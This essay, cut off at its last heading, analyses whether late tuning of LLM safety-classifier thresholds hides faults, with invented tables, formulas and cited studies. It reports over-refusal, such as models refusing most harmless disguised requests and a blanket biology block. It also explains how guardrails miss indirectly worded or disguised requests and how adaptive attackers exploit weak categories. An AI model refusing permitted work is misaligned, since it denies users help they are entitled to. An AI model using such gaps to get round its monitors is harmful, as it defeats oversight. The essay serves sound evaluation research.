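# Can tuning safety thresholds last hide faults in the underlying model?

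## What a safety threshold is and how it could hide a fault

A safety threshold is the score at or above which an AI system flags a request or answer, and usually blocks it. The score comes from a classifier (a program trained to sort items into classes), and a higher score means the item is more likely to be harmful. Companies that offer large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, run these classifiers alongside the model because a model trained to refuse harmful requests still answers some of them.

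Developers often choose the threshold late. They train the model and the classifiers, leave both as they are, and then adjust the threshold until the safety figures meet their targets. The worry is that a well-chosen threshold could let a defective classifier or model meet those targets, so nobody looks for the defect.

### The path of a request

Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot how a plant toxin damages the kidneys. Her question first meets an input classifier, before the language model has produced a word. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* calls such a classifier a guardrail model: it judges whether a piece of content is safe and, if not, which policy the content breaks, and it does nothing else. Say it gives her question a score of 0.55. With the threshold at 0.80 the question goes on to the language model. With the threshold at 0.40 it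 stops here. (The text under review can be more than her question. On Claude Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers also check files and search results that the model reads, so a user can trigger a block with words she never typed.)

If the question gets through, the language model either answers or declines. Its tendency to decline comes from training and is spread across its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. This tendency has no cut-off that an operator could move. A developer can steer the model with written instructions, but changing the tendency itself requires more training.

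An output classifier screens an answer as the model writes it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at Anthropic that scores the answer after every token (a word or a piece of one). Each score estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off once a score passes the threshold.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) changed this layout in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They had one classifier read the answer together with the question, since an answer full of code words can look innocent by itself. Then they put two such classifiers in a row. The first uses little compute and scores all traffic. It passes suspicious exchanges to a slower, more accurate classifier, and only this second one can cause a refusal. In the final version, the first is a probe, a small classifier that reads the language model's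 activations, which are intermediate numbers the model computes anyway. The two thresholds follow different rules. In an earlier version of the pair, they set the first threshold to flag the vast majority of attacks from their own test sets, which sent about a tenth of all traffic to the second classifier. They set the second threshold so that this classifier, working alone, would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real users' chatbot conversations.

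A flagged request can end in a plain block or in a fallback, where a less capable model takes over. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) describe both in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*. If the developer has set up fallback and the block comes before any output, the answer starts with the second model; if the block comes midway, the second model continues from the partial text. Bricken and colleagues also distinguish a classifier's block from the language model's own refusal. Both reach the developer's software with the label "refusal", so a count of that label alone combines the two.

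Companies differ in who they allow to change a threshold. According to Google's *Safety settings*, developers can choose a blocking level for each category of harm and send it with every request. Google leaves the filters off by default in recent Gemini models, citing the model's "inherent safety". Developers cannot adjust the protections against core harms, such as content that endangers children. In an example from Google's *Safety and content filters*, an answer scores 0.95 for dangerous content and 0.11 for harassment, and the filter blocks it because of the first score. The guide describes the filters as a barrier that does not directly influence the model's behaviour.

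In early 2025, Microsoft was stricter about turning filters off. According to its *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*, customers could configure the filters but needed the company's approval to turn them off. OpenAI can return scores for the request and the answer while the model generates as usual, and the developer then decides where to set the threshold. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide offers a ready-made "flagged" result as a first pass and warns that even a refusal can be flagged. Changing any of these settings does not change the model or the classifier.

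Users of Anthropic's newest models can adjust less. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, users can turn off automatic fallback, so that the conversation pauses when a request is flagged. Organisations with a legitimate need can also apply to verification programmes, one of which offers fewer cybersecurity restrictions.

### Scores and error rates

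The idea of separating scoring from deciding is older than chatbots. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a guide to the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, compares scoring to estimating the chance of rain, and deciding to choosing whether to take an umbrella. The following table shows invented results for one classifier, with one set of scores, on 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful requests.

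| Threshold | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, let through | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 990 | 60% | 1% |
| 0.40 | 90 | 10 | 80 | 920 | 90% | 8% |

The detection rate, also known as the true-positive rate or recall, is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. The two rates at a given threshold make up an operating point, so each row is one operating point. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* explains that raising a threshold generally reduces both true and false positives, and lowering it generally increases both. The nurse, whose score is 0.55, is one of the 80 harmless users whom the classifier flags at the lower threshold. If the system then refuses her, that is an over-refusal.

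The better row depends on the product. Artificial Analysis advises leaning towards catching harm in clinical tools and child-safety systems, and towards letting harmless requests through in consumer chat and creative tools.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common measure that doesn't depend on the threshold. Google's *Classification* defines it as the probability that a random positive example ranks above a random negative one. With 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, there are 100,000 pairs of one harmful and one harmless request, and AUROC is the share in which the harmful request has the higher score. A perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1.0, and random guessing has one of 0.5. Both rows of the table have the same AUROC because moving the threshold doesn't change any request's score.

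How does a developer arrive at 0.80 in the first place? Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write down the usual recipe. Take a calibration set C of harmless requests and a false-positive budget α, the share of harmless requests that the developer is willing to flag. Then, with s(x) for the score of request x:

threshold = the (1 − α) quantile of the scores s(x), for all x in C

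For a budget of 1% and 1,000 harmless requests, the threshold is the tenth-highest score, so ten requests score at or above it, as in the table's first row. Tehabsim and colleagues call the rate on new traffic the realised false-positive rate. It can differ from the budget if real users write differently from the people who wrote the calibration set.

This procedure uses no harmful requests, so a classifier that misses an entire kind of attack can meet its false-positive budget as exactly as a good one does. Checking AUROC only partly guards against this. Tehabsim and colleagues studied detectors of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) and found cases where AUROC was high but the detection rate for a particular family of attacks was low. This can happen because AUROC averages the detection rate over all false-positive rates, including rates too high for any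 company to accept.

### Why the threshold comes last

Staged tuning means setting the larger components first, then adjusting the few remaining parameters, such as thresholds. The scikit-learn guide gives a simple example, in which changing a classifier's threshold from the default of 0.5 to a tuned value of about 0.02 changes the final labels but not the scores or curves. The guide says never to tune the threshold on the data used to train the classifier. Scores tend to look cleaner on training examples than on new ones, so a threshold that suits the training data may not suit new data.

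The main attraction of adjusting a threshold is speed. Changing the number takes minutes, and with Google's interface it takes one line in a request. Retraining takes far longer. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic spent several weeks getting its biology classifier to block fewer harmless questions. The company rewrote the classifier's rules, consulted experts, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. A threshold is also easy to put back if the change was a mistake, and one classifier can serve a hospital and a games studio at different settings.

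### Fault and masking

A fault here means a defect in a component that changing the threshold does not remove. The classifier in the table could have one if, for example, the ten harmful requests it still misses at 0.40 are all questions about poisons phrased as riddles, which it scores like ordinary conversation.

At a threshold of 0.80, the classifier missed forty harmful requests. Thirty of those misses were an operating-point failure: the classifier ranked the requests well above nearly all harmless ones, but the threshold was too high to catch them. Lowering it to 0.40 fixed this. The other ten misses, the riddles, are a ranking failure. They don't score above harmless requests, so no threshold separates the two. To flag the riddles, the developer would have to lower the threshold to the level of ordinary conversation and block much of it. The overall AUROC would do little to reveal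 this failure. If the other ninety harmful requests outrank a harmless one in 98% of pairs, and the riddles do so in half of theirs, the AUROC is still about 0.93.

Suppose the release target is a detection rate of at least 90% with a false-positive rate of at most 10%. At a threshold of 0.80 the system fails, and someone might study the misses and find the riddles. At 0.40 it passes, with a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 8%, but the riddles still get through. This is an example of masking, in which a tuned parameter brings the reported figures to target while a fault remains.

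Under that definition, whether a threshold masks a fault depends on which results the developer reports. If the developer had published a separate detection rate for riddles, readers would have seen that it was zero, and the same threshold would not have masked the fault. The fault can also be in a different component from the threshold, as when a strict output classifier makes up for a language model that has become worse at refusing.

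Openly declaring a trade-off is not masking, even when the setting is very blunt. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. On release day, Bricken and colleagues described the model's safeguards as "deliberately conservative" and warned that harmless technical work would sometimes trigger them. The company later wrote that it had purposely blocked a "safety margin" of requests that were very probably harmless. Blocking nearly a whole subject is poor evidence that a classifier can tell a weapon-maker's question from a student's, but Anthropic did not present it as such evidence. It would be masking if a company published only the high detection rate that such a setting produces and let readers take it for precise recognition.

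Tuning a threshold can hide a fault even when nobody intends to deceive. An engineer asked to meet a target does her job by adjusting the threshold until the target is met, and she may never learn which requests make up the last ten misses. Software may also choose the threshold automatically. Scikit-learn includes a tool that searches for the threshold that scores best on a chosen metric, and the search runs the same way whether the remaining errors are scattered or all of one kind.

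### Three views of late tuning

One view is that late tuning hides faults, because developers who can meet their targets by adjusting the threshold no longer have a reason to find out why the model missed them. A second view is that the threshold should be set last, because even excellent scores need a cut-off, and the right one depends on costs and traffic that are unknown during training. A third view is that only the deployed system counts, so a weakness in one layer matters little if the layers together stop harmful answers and let harmless users through.

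Much of the disagreement is about which faults a threshold can repair. In the invented example, it could repair only one of the two groups of errors, the thirty misses and the ten riddles, but real errors do not come sorted into groups. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) examines whether models that read images as well as text rank a dangerous scene wrongly when they call it safe, or only label it wrongly. For the models that ranked best, a shared threshold repaired only part of the excess error.

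More refusals may not mean better recognition of harm. In the table they don't, because the lower threshold flags more of everything while the scores stay the same. It is harder to tell when a language model refuses more after further training, because the training may have changed what the model can recognise or only made it more likely to refuse.

Two practical questions remain. The first is whether an outsider can tell from a company's published figures that a threshold is masking a fault, or whether that takes the raw scores or access to the model with its classifiers switched off. The second is whether working in stages, with the threshold set last, prevents masking. A team that tests each component before anyone adjusts the threshold has a chance to find faults early. But if it finalizes the components and tests only the finished system, the threshold is the only thing it can still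 change when the results are poor.

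## The view that late tuning hides faults

According to this view, a safety figure that a developer has tuned to meet a target is weak evidence about the underlying components. Moving a threshold can nearly always bring one chosen figure to the required value, whether the classifier is excellent, mediocre or misses an entire kind of harm. Climate modellers describe a similar problem as compensating errors, and machine-learning engineers describe one as entanglement between components.

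Late tuning can mask faults when a developer reports only one of the two error rates, averages results across kinds of harm, or reports only the combined result of two layers. Invented numbers illustrate each case. Real scores seldom form bell curves, but the argument does not depend on their exact shape.

### Equal test scores, unequal models

The general problem is older than guardrails for chatbots. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues described it in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A pipeline is the whole procedure that turns training data into a finished model. The final check is usually on held-out examples, which come from the same source as the training data but are not used in training. They call a pipeline underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on that check.

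The pipeline searches for a model f with low average loss on the training distribution P. Let F* be the set of all models whose loss is close to the lowest. The held-out test can show that a model belongs to F* but can't distinguish it from the other members. The model the developer gets may depend on the random seed, an arbitrary number that fixes the chance elements of training.

Members of F* can then behave very differently on data from another source. D'Amour and colleagues contrasted this with a more familiar failure, in which the training data favor the wrong rule. Their example was a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted the label in the training images, so any well-trained model would rely on them. With underspecification, the data do not determine which rule is right, and two training runs that differ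 only in their seed can produce a sound model and an unsound one with the same score. D'Amour and colleagues found evidence of this in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

Their paper is about how pipelines select among models, and it applies to thresholds by analogy. The models in F* look alike because they happen to do equally well on the test. A developer who can also set a threshold can make unequal classifiers look alike on whichever figure she reports.

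### Reporting one error rate

Let the scores of harmless requests follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores of harmful requests follow the same curve, shifted up so that its mean is d. A larger d means less overlap and so a better classifier. In a normal distribution, 95% of values lie above the point 1.645 standard deviations below the mean. A developer who wants to flag 95% of harmful requests therefore gets:

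threshold = d − 1.645

false-positive rate = 1 − Φ(d − 1.645)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that lies below z. The table applies the two formulas to three classifiers. Its last column shows what happens if the developer fixes the false-positive rate at 1% instead.

| d | AUROC | Threshold for 95% detection | False-positive rate at that threshold | Detection rate if false positives are held at 1% |
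|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.998 | 2.355 | 0.9% | 95% |
| 3 | 0.983 | 1.355 | 8.8% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.355 | 36% | 37% |

A company could truthfully say "our filter blocks 95% of harmful requests" about any of the three without revealing that the worst also blocks more than a third of harmless users. Publishing only the false-positive rate would leave out as much, as the last column shows.

Something similar happens with real models. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four small open language models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes, first in plain text and then disguised with look-alike characters. Under the disguise, the models refused between 91% and 99% of the harmful requests, a range barely wider than four identical models would show by chance, but between 30% and 99% of the harmless ones. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B refused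 99% of both kinds, so its refusals no longer depended on whether a request was harmful. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B refused 91% of the harmful requests and 30% of the harmless ones. A test that used only harmful requests would rate Llama slightly above Qwen.

The experiment shows how a single figure can hide a fault, but it involves no threshold, so it doesn't show how tuning could. The size of the effect also depends on how the requests are disguised. When they were disguised with another alphabet, Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones, which is poor but shows some ability to tell them apart.

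A single figure can also hide an improvement. Zhang and colleagues tracked refusals through the successive post-training stages of one published recipe. Refusal of disguised harmful requests went from 99% to 94%, a change too small to be statistically clear, while the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from 20 to 46 percentage points. A team whose only target is the refusal of harmful requests would see no gain on that target from such an improvement, so it has little reason to attempt one.

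*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), a thesis, gives an example with a formal pass mark. It concerns a system that looks up construction regulations before answering, and attackers who plant false documents among them. Six of seven defensive configurations met the criterion for a low attack success rate. Some kept the planted documents out and still answered nearly every question. Others refused most questions, which lowered their accuracy by 58 to 74 percentage points when no attack was under way. Under the usual definition, a refusal counts as a failed attack, so the criterion could not distinguish the two. According to the thesis, reports on the earlier defences it covers never give the share of questions refused alongside the attack success rate, although the figure would be easy to add.

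### Averaging over kinds of harm

Suppose a developer publishes both error rates, but only as overall averages. In her test, 95% of the harmful requests belong to familiar categories that the classifier handles very well (d = 4). The other 5% belong to a category it barely recognises (d = 0.5).

She starts with the threshold of 2.355, which would give 95% detection if every category were familiar. The weak category drags the result down to about 90%, so she lowers the threshold to 1.57 and gets:

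detection rate = 0.95 × 0.992 + 0.05 × 0.142 ≈ 0.95

false-positive rate = 1 − Φ(1.57) ≈ 0.058

The classifier meets the target, and a 5.8% false positive rate may be tolerable, but it still misses 86% of the weak category. In a test of 1,000 harmful requests, 950 familiar and 50 from the weak category, the 50 remaining misses are about 7 familiar requests and 43 weak ones. The overall AUROC is 0.98, about the same as for the earlier table's d = 3 classifier, which has no weak category.

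Lowering the threshold caught about 46 more harmful requests, but some 40 of those were in the familiar categories, where detection was already at 95%. The developer made up for a failure in one category by becoming stricter in the others, which made the false-positive rate six times as high. To catch 95% of the weak category, she would have to set the threshold at about −1.15 and flag 87% of harmless requests.

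The average also depends on how the developer weights the results, which readers may not know. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) asks researchers to explain how they average their results, because weighting requests equally can give a different average from weighting categories equally when categories differ in size. If the developer gave the familiar group and the weak category equal weight, her 95% would become 57%. The higher number is a fair forecast if real harmful traffic has the same mix as the test. That is hard to know in advance, since people who assemble a test tend to include the harms they have already thought of.

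### Combining two layers

Two hypothetical systems each have a language model behind a filter. In system A, the model would answer 2% of harmful requests, and the filter misses 10%. In system B, the model would answer 20%, and the filter misses 1%. If the errors are independent, users get answers to 0.2% of harmful requests in both systems.

| System | Model answers | Filter misses | Harmful requests answered, filter working | Filter missing half | Filter off |
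|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 10% | 0.2% | 1% | 2% |
| B | 20% | 1% | 0.2% | 10% | 20% |

Out of 10,000 harmful requests, each system answers 20. Switch off the filters and system A answers 200, while system B answers 2,000.

A late adjustment can turn A into B. Suppose a new version of the language model answers 20% of harmful requests instead of 2%. The developer notices that the system's figure has risen from 0.2% to 2% and lowers the filter's threshold until it misses 1% of harmful requests instead of 10%, which brings the figure back to 0.2%. For a filter with d = 4, this raises the false-positive rate from about 0.3% to 4.7%. The increase is visible, but it looks like the effect of a cautious filter rather than a symptom of a weakened model.

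The assumption of independence flatters both systems. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write out the general formula for two layers that judge the same input. If p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which harmful requests get past each layer, and ρ is the correlation between the two kinds of failure, then:

share that gets past both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With ρ = 0, this is the simple product. With a weak correlation of ρ = 0.1, the share that gets through triples to about 0.6% in both systems. In the worst case for A, its filter misses every request that its model would answer, and 2% gets through. The worst case for B is 1%, because its filter never misses more than that. So B may even be safer than A while the filters work.

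Evidence from real filters suggests that their errors overlap with the model's. For *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) prepared three wordings of each of 647 harmful requests, keeping the intent the same but varying how openly it was stated. Google's Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the requests in the bluntest wording and 340 in the least explicit one. Karne then set each of seven monitors, a mix of guardrails and probes, to flag 1% of ordinary chatbot conversations. Every monitor caught a larger share of the requests the model refused than of those it answered.

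One of the monitors, a guardrail called Qwen3Guard, missed about 60% of the least explicit requests. If its misses had been unrelated to the model's behaviour, it would have missed about 205 of the 340 requests that the model answered, but it missed about 250. Karne traced the overlap to a shortcut that the model and the monitors share, which is to treat explicit wording as a sign of harm. Loosening the thresholds as far as a 10% false-positive rate narrowed the gap but did not close it, whereas retraining Qwen3Guard on varied wordings raised its detection of answered requests from 24% to 89%. The weakness was therefore largely a fault in the classifier, which adjusting the threshold alone would not have fixed.

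Alotaibi and Ahmed tested whether seven safeguards around an older open model, Vicuna-7B, tend to fail on the same harmful tasks. As a baseline, they ran the same attack twice with no safeguard and found a correlation of 0.62 between the two runs in which tasks succeeded. No pair of safeguards differed measurably from that level. Much of the agreement arose because some tasks are easier to elicit than others, so the result does not prove that the safeguards share a defect. But it does make it unsafe to estimate the full stack's failure rate by multiplying the safeguards' separate failure rates. Wherever the measurements were precise enough for a comparison, that estimate was lower than the share of attacks that succeeded against the full stack.

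### From a safeguard's score to the deployed system

Wu, Zhang and Yu argued in September 2026 that a better safeguard score does not by itself support a stronger claim about the deployed system. System B's filter could truthfully be advertised as missing a tenth as many harmful requests as system A's, but both systems let the same share through, and B depends far more on its filter. To judge the system from the filter's score, a reader also needs to know what the model does with the requests that the filter misses.

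*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) also starts from the point that a filter's success at classifying prompts does not establish how it changes the behaviour of a complete chatbot. The study places Jev, a model that can serve as an input filter, in front of a chatbot and measures how often harmful prompts are still answered and harmless ones refused as the threshold changes.

Algorithm selection, the task of choosing which program to run on a given problem, offers a mathematical parallel. Some selectors choose a family of algorithms and then one algorithm within it. *Partition Scores Are Not System Scores* (2026) proves that a report on the choice of family alone cannot establish which of two selectors works better in use. Adding the smallest and largest losses that the choice within the family could cause gives only a range for the difference between the selectors, and that range may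 include zero. The theorem does not carry over directly to a filter in front of a language model, which is a different kind of system, but in both cases the published score leaves out what happens after the scored part has done its work.

This argument is compatible with late tuning. Someone who cares only about the deployed system could accept all of it and conclude that companies should test the whole system. But if the argument is right, a company that lowers a filter's threshold and sees the filter's detection rate rise cannot claim that the product has become safer by the same amount.

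### Why a hidden fault matters later

A fault in the underlying model matters even when the system meets its targets, because those targets apply only to the test conditions. A masked fault can become visible as soon as those conditions change.

Traffic is what is most likely to change. The classifier discussed earlier has a 95% detection rate and one weak category. If that category grows from 5% to 30% of harmful requests, the overall detection rate drops to 74%, even though the classifier and its threshold are unchanged. New harms can lower the detection rate in the same way, and so can new ways of asking about old ones.

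Attackers can produce the same shift on purpose. An attacker who discovers the weak category will send only that kind of input, and the classifier will detect just 14% of it. Attackers can also adapt after the threshold is set. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) tested a detector with a fixed rule and threshold and found that an adaptive attack succeeded in nearly every case. Adaptive attackers can target a sound classifier too, but they have much less searching to do when the classifier has a masked fault.

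Updates are a less obvious risk. Companies sometimes loosen a filter because it annoys harmless users, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology classifier. Suppose that the filters in systems A and B each begin to miss another 4% of harmful requests. The share answered rises from 0.2% to 0.28% in A, but from 0.2% to 1% in B. The increase is ten times as large in B, and an engineer who knows only that both systems started at 0.2% has no reason to expect the difference.

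Finally, a company may use the language model without its filter, perhaps in an internal tool, or release the weights so that anyone can. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) notes that some models run without external safeguards, and argues that outside screening cannot replace a model's own judgement. Its experiments with hateful content also show how much a system's rate of harmful responses depends on the filter. Behind a guardrail called Llama Guard, the older model GPT-4 Turbo still gave harmful responses at a rate above 30%. Behind OpenAI's Moderation API, the rate was below 5.3% for every model tested. The lower figure would greatly understate how often GPT-4 Turbo gives harmful responses without a filter.

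How much this matters depends on what the model could do if it answered. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a forum post, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities, and had responded with safeguards. The case for releasing such a model depends on those safeguards, not on the model lacking dangerous knowledge. If a filter fails, a model that answers 20% of harmful requests would then allow more harm than one that answers 2%.

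### Whether fuller reporting would expose the fault

A sceptic may reply that late tuning is harmless as long as companies disclose enough, and that the fault in these examples was incomplete reporting. If the developer had published her false-positive rate and a result for each category, everyone would have seen the 36% and the 14%.

For the first two routes, the reply is largely right, and such disclosure is practical. HiveTrace's guardrail leaderboard keeps the two error rates apart until the last step. For each dataset, it takes the harmonic mean of the share of harmless content let through and the share of harmful content caught. It then takes the harmonic mean across related datasets, which pulls the score towards the weakest one. If the classifier with the weak category were tested on its two groups as separate datasets, with the same harmless requests in each, it would score about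 0.39 instead of 0.95. Presentation also matters. The guardrail comparison that Artificial Analysis made in partnership with Nvidia leads with average recall and shows over-refusal in a later chart, where only readers who keep going will see it.

But a false-positive rate measured on one set of harmless requests may not hold for another. Alotaibi and Ahmed set several safeguards to block 1% of a collection of general instructions and found that the rate differed on other harmless collections. Zhang and colleagues make a related criticism of how developers test filters against disguised prompts. Measuring false positives on plain text doesn't show how often a filter blocks harmless text that is disguised. They read eleven papers on such attacks and the two widely used over-refusal benchmarks, and concluded that neither literature covers false positives on disguised harmless content. One earlier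 benchmark had put both harmless and harmful text through the same ten ciphers, but it used the harmless text only to check whether models could decode it.

Results broken down by category have a similar limit, because somebody must think of the category. The riddles about poisons from the earlier example would be counted under "poisons", and that category's average would hide the results for the riddles. Finer categories help until they contain too few examples to measure reliably. A classifier that misses a fifth of the cases in a category will still catch all of ten test examples about 11% of the time.

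D'Amour and colleagues recommended supplementing a single held-out score with stress tests, which check for particular behaviour that a model ought to have. One kind splits results by category, another uses test data that differ from the training data in a known way, and a third changes one feature of an example and checks whether the output changes when it should not. Karne's three wordings are a test of the third kind, and they revealed a weakness that standard disclosure would not have made clear. The monitors all had a false-positive rate of 1% on ordinary conversations, and AUROC stayed above 0.85 for most of them. The gap between refused and answered requests appeared within every category of harm, so a table of detection rates by category would not have isolated it. Karne found it by sorting the requests by whether the language model answered them.

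The sceptic's reply is weakest against the two-layer case. If system B has a better filter, with d at about 5 instead of 4, that filter can miss 1% of harmful requests with the same 0.3% false positive rate as system A's filter. The two companies could then honestly publish identical error rates for their complete systems in every category of harm. To tell A from B, a reader would need to know how often each language model answers harmful requests without a filter.

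## The view that setting the threshold last is sound

The case for setting the threshold last comes from decision theory. The probability that a request is harmful depends only on the request, but the right response also depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, which can change while the request stays the same. On this view, a developer should first train a classifier to estimate the probability as accurately as possible, then set the threshold according to how serious each kind of mistake is.

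Elkan (2001) based *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* on the rule that one should choose the action with the lowest expected cost, even if another action would be better in the most likely case. For example, a bank can be right to refuse a large credit-card payment that is probably legitimate, because it would lose so much if the payment were fraudulent.

### From costs to a threshold

Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, C_FP the cost of flagging a harmless request, and C_FN the cost of missing a harmful one. Correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the request then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and letting it through has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is at least as good when

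(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging a request is a 1 / (1 + 99) = 0.01 probability of harm. With 100 requests that each have a 1% chance of being harmful, flagging them all causes 99 false alarms on average, and letting them all through causes one miss on average, which is equally bad. So a developer who flags requests that are 98% likely to be harmless may be acting sensibly, and a high false-positive rate is not always a symptom of a bad classifier.

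The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about one in a hundred requests with a score of 0.01 is harmful. Many classifiers are not calibrated. Elkan discussed naive Bayes, a simple method that treats each piece of evidence as independent. Its probabilities are usually too extreme, but it tends to rank examples in the right order. He advised finding, by experiment, the score that corresponds to the desired probability and using it as the threshold. This late adjustment repairs a real defect, because only the scale of the scores was wrong.

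Another reason to set the threshold last is that it depends on the share of real requests that are harmful. Elkan proved a formula for correcting probabilities when the share of harmful examples changes but the mix of examples within the harmful and harmless groups stays the same. Suppose a developer trained a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, and one real request in 1,000 is harmful. The odds that any request is harmful are then 999 times lower than its score implies. To flag requests with at least a 1% chance of being harmful, the developer would set the threshold at about 0.91 on the original scale. The developer needs to know the real share of harmful requests to calculate this threshold, but does not need to retrain the classifier.

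The costs are harder to defend than the formula. There is no standard figure for the harm of missing a question about weapons, and even simple cost tables can be wrong. Elkan pointed out a mistake in the costs supplied with a well-known set of German loan records. A bank that refuses a loan has the same cash whether or not the applicant would have repaid it, but the table assigned a cost to refusing good customers and none to refusing bad ones. He also noted that costs can differ from one example to the next. Missing an insult does less harm than missing a recipe for nerve gas, so the two would need different thresholds.

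The formula can also be used in reverse, to check what ratio of harms a threshold implies. A threshold of 0.80 on calibrated scores is right only if a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, which a company using that threshold for dangerous requests would find hard to justify. But some ratio will fit any threshold, including one picked to meet a target, so finding a ratio that fits doesn't show that the threshold is right.

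### Making the best use of a score

Developers often set a limit on the false-positive rate when they can't quantify the harm of each kind of mistake. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933, shows that the rule that catches the most harmful requests within a given limit flags those with a likelihood ratio above some cut-off. The likelihood ratio is how probable a request is among harmful requests divided by how probable it is among harmless ones.

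To apply the lemma exactly, a developer must know both distributions, or at least have a score that ranks requests in the same order as the likelihood ratio. A calibrated probability based on everything in the request does this. The lemma also assumes a fixed mix of harmful requests. If attackers change the mix, the likelihood ratios change, and the old rule may no longer be the best.

Setting the threshold last can make the best use of a classifier's scores, but it can't recover information in the request that the classifier missed. In the earlier bell-curve examples, a higher score always meant a higher likelihood ratio, so no other rule based on those scores could do better than a threshold. But the weakest classifier still caught far fewer harmful requests than the best one at the same false-positive rate.

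Defenders of late thresholds can add that moving a threshold does not change how the model scores requests. If riddles about poisons scored like ordinary conversation before the change, they still do afterwards, and anyone who inspects the scores can find them. Retraining changes the scores, so engineers have to look for faults again. This is a fair argument for thresholds, but it only helps people who have the scores and know which requests were harmful, and a chatbot's users usually have neither the scores nor that knowledge.

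### Group thresholds in fairness research

Research on fairness in lending and similar decisions provides a large test of setting thresholds last. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposes a way to give a classifier the same true-positive and false-positive rates in every demographic group, a condition it calls equalized odds. The trained model stays unchanged, and each group gets its own threshold. Where a single threshold per group can't equalize the rates, the system chooses at random between two.

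They proved that this is close to optimal if the model's score is close to the true probability. Let d be the largest difference, over all groups, outcomes and thresholds, between the share of people who pass with the model's score and the share who would pass with the true probability. For losses between 0 and 1, the adjusted classifier's expected loss is at most 2√2 × d above that of the best classifier with equalized odds. If d is one percentage point, the extra loss is at most about 0.028.

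Hardt and colleagues illustrated the method with 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They assumed that lending to someone who defaults costs 82/18 times as much as refusing someone who would have repaid. By the cost rule, the lender should then approve anyone with at least an 82% chance of repaying. One threshold for everybody earned 99.3% of the maximum profit. Giving borrowers who would repay the same chance of a loan in every group earned 92.8%, and full equalized odds earned 80.2%.

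Equalized odds costs so much because the lender has to classify everyone as poorly as it classifies the group for which the score works worst. Hardt and colleagues saw this as an advantage because the lender now loses money when its predictions are poor, and so has a reason to improve them. Setting the threshold last can therefore expose a fault in the model if the developer has to meet the target in every group.

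They advised investing in better features and more data before using their method, and warned that a classifier can be close to optimal under their condition and still be poor in absolute terms. They also found a limit to what inspecting scores can reveal. They constructed two populations, one in which the best score relied on group membership and another in which it relied on something like wealth, which predicts repayment directly. The scores, groups and outcomes had the same joint distribution in both, so tests of those alone could show that a classifier treated groups differently but not which of the two explanations was right.

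In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested whether changing the training works better than changing thresholds, as many researchers had assumed. They trained 11,000 models in eleven tests on six datasets, and most of the datasets came from a US census survey. The tasks included predicting income, employment and health insurance. In each test, they trained 50 versions of each of 20 methods. Four methods were standard types of model, and the other sixteen added a fairness technique that altered either the data or the training.

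Earlier comparisons of fairness methods had two flaws. Some methods started from a better model, and many only had to equalise error rates roughly, while the threshold method had to equalise them exactly. Cruz and Hardt dealt with the first flaw by "unprocessing" each model, which means choosing its group thresholds again for accuracy alone, to show how good its underlying scores are. They dealt with the second by allowing the threshold method the same gap in error rates as the methods it was compared with.

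They then took the most accurate model in each test and adjusted only its group thresholds. At every permitted gap in error rates, the adjusted model matched or beat all the others, within statistical error. On three of the five census datasets, the most accurate model had come from a fairness method. Training still mattered, but it helped by producing better scores, as the decision-theory view would predict.

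This evidence is strong for tabular data but weaker for chatbots, because Cruz and Hardt did not test text or images. Group thresholds also require the system to know which group each case belongs to. A census record includes a person's race, but a disguised request about poison has no label for the kind of harm it involves, and a filter that could reliably supply one would already have solved much of the problem.

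### When correction after training fails

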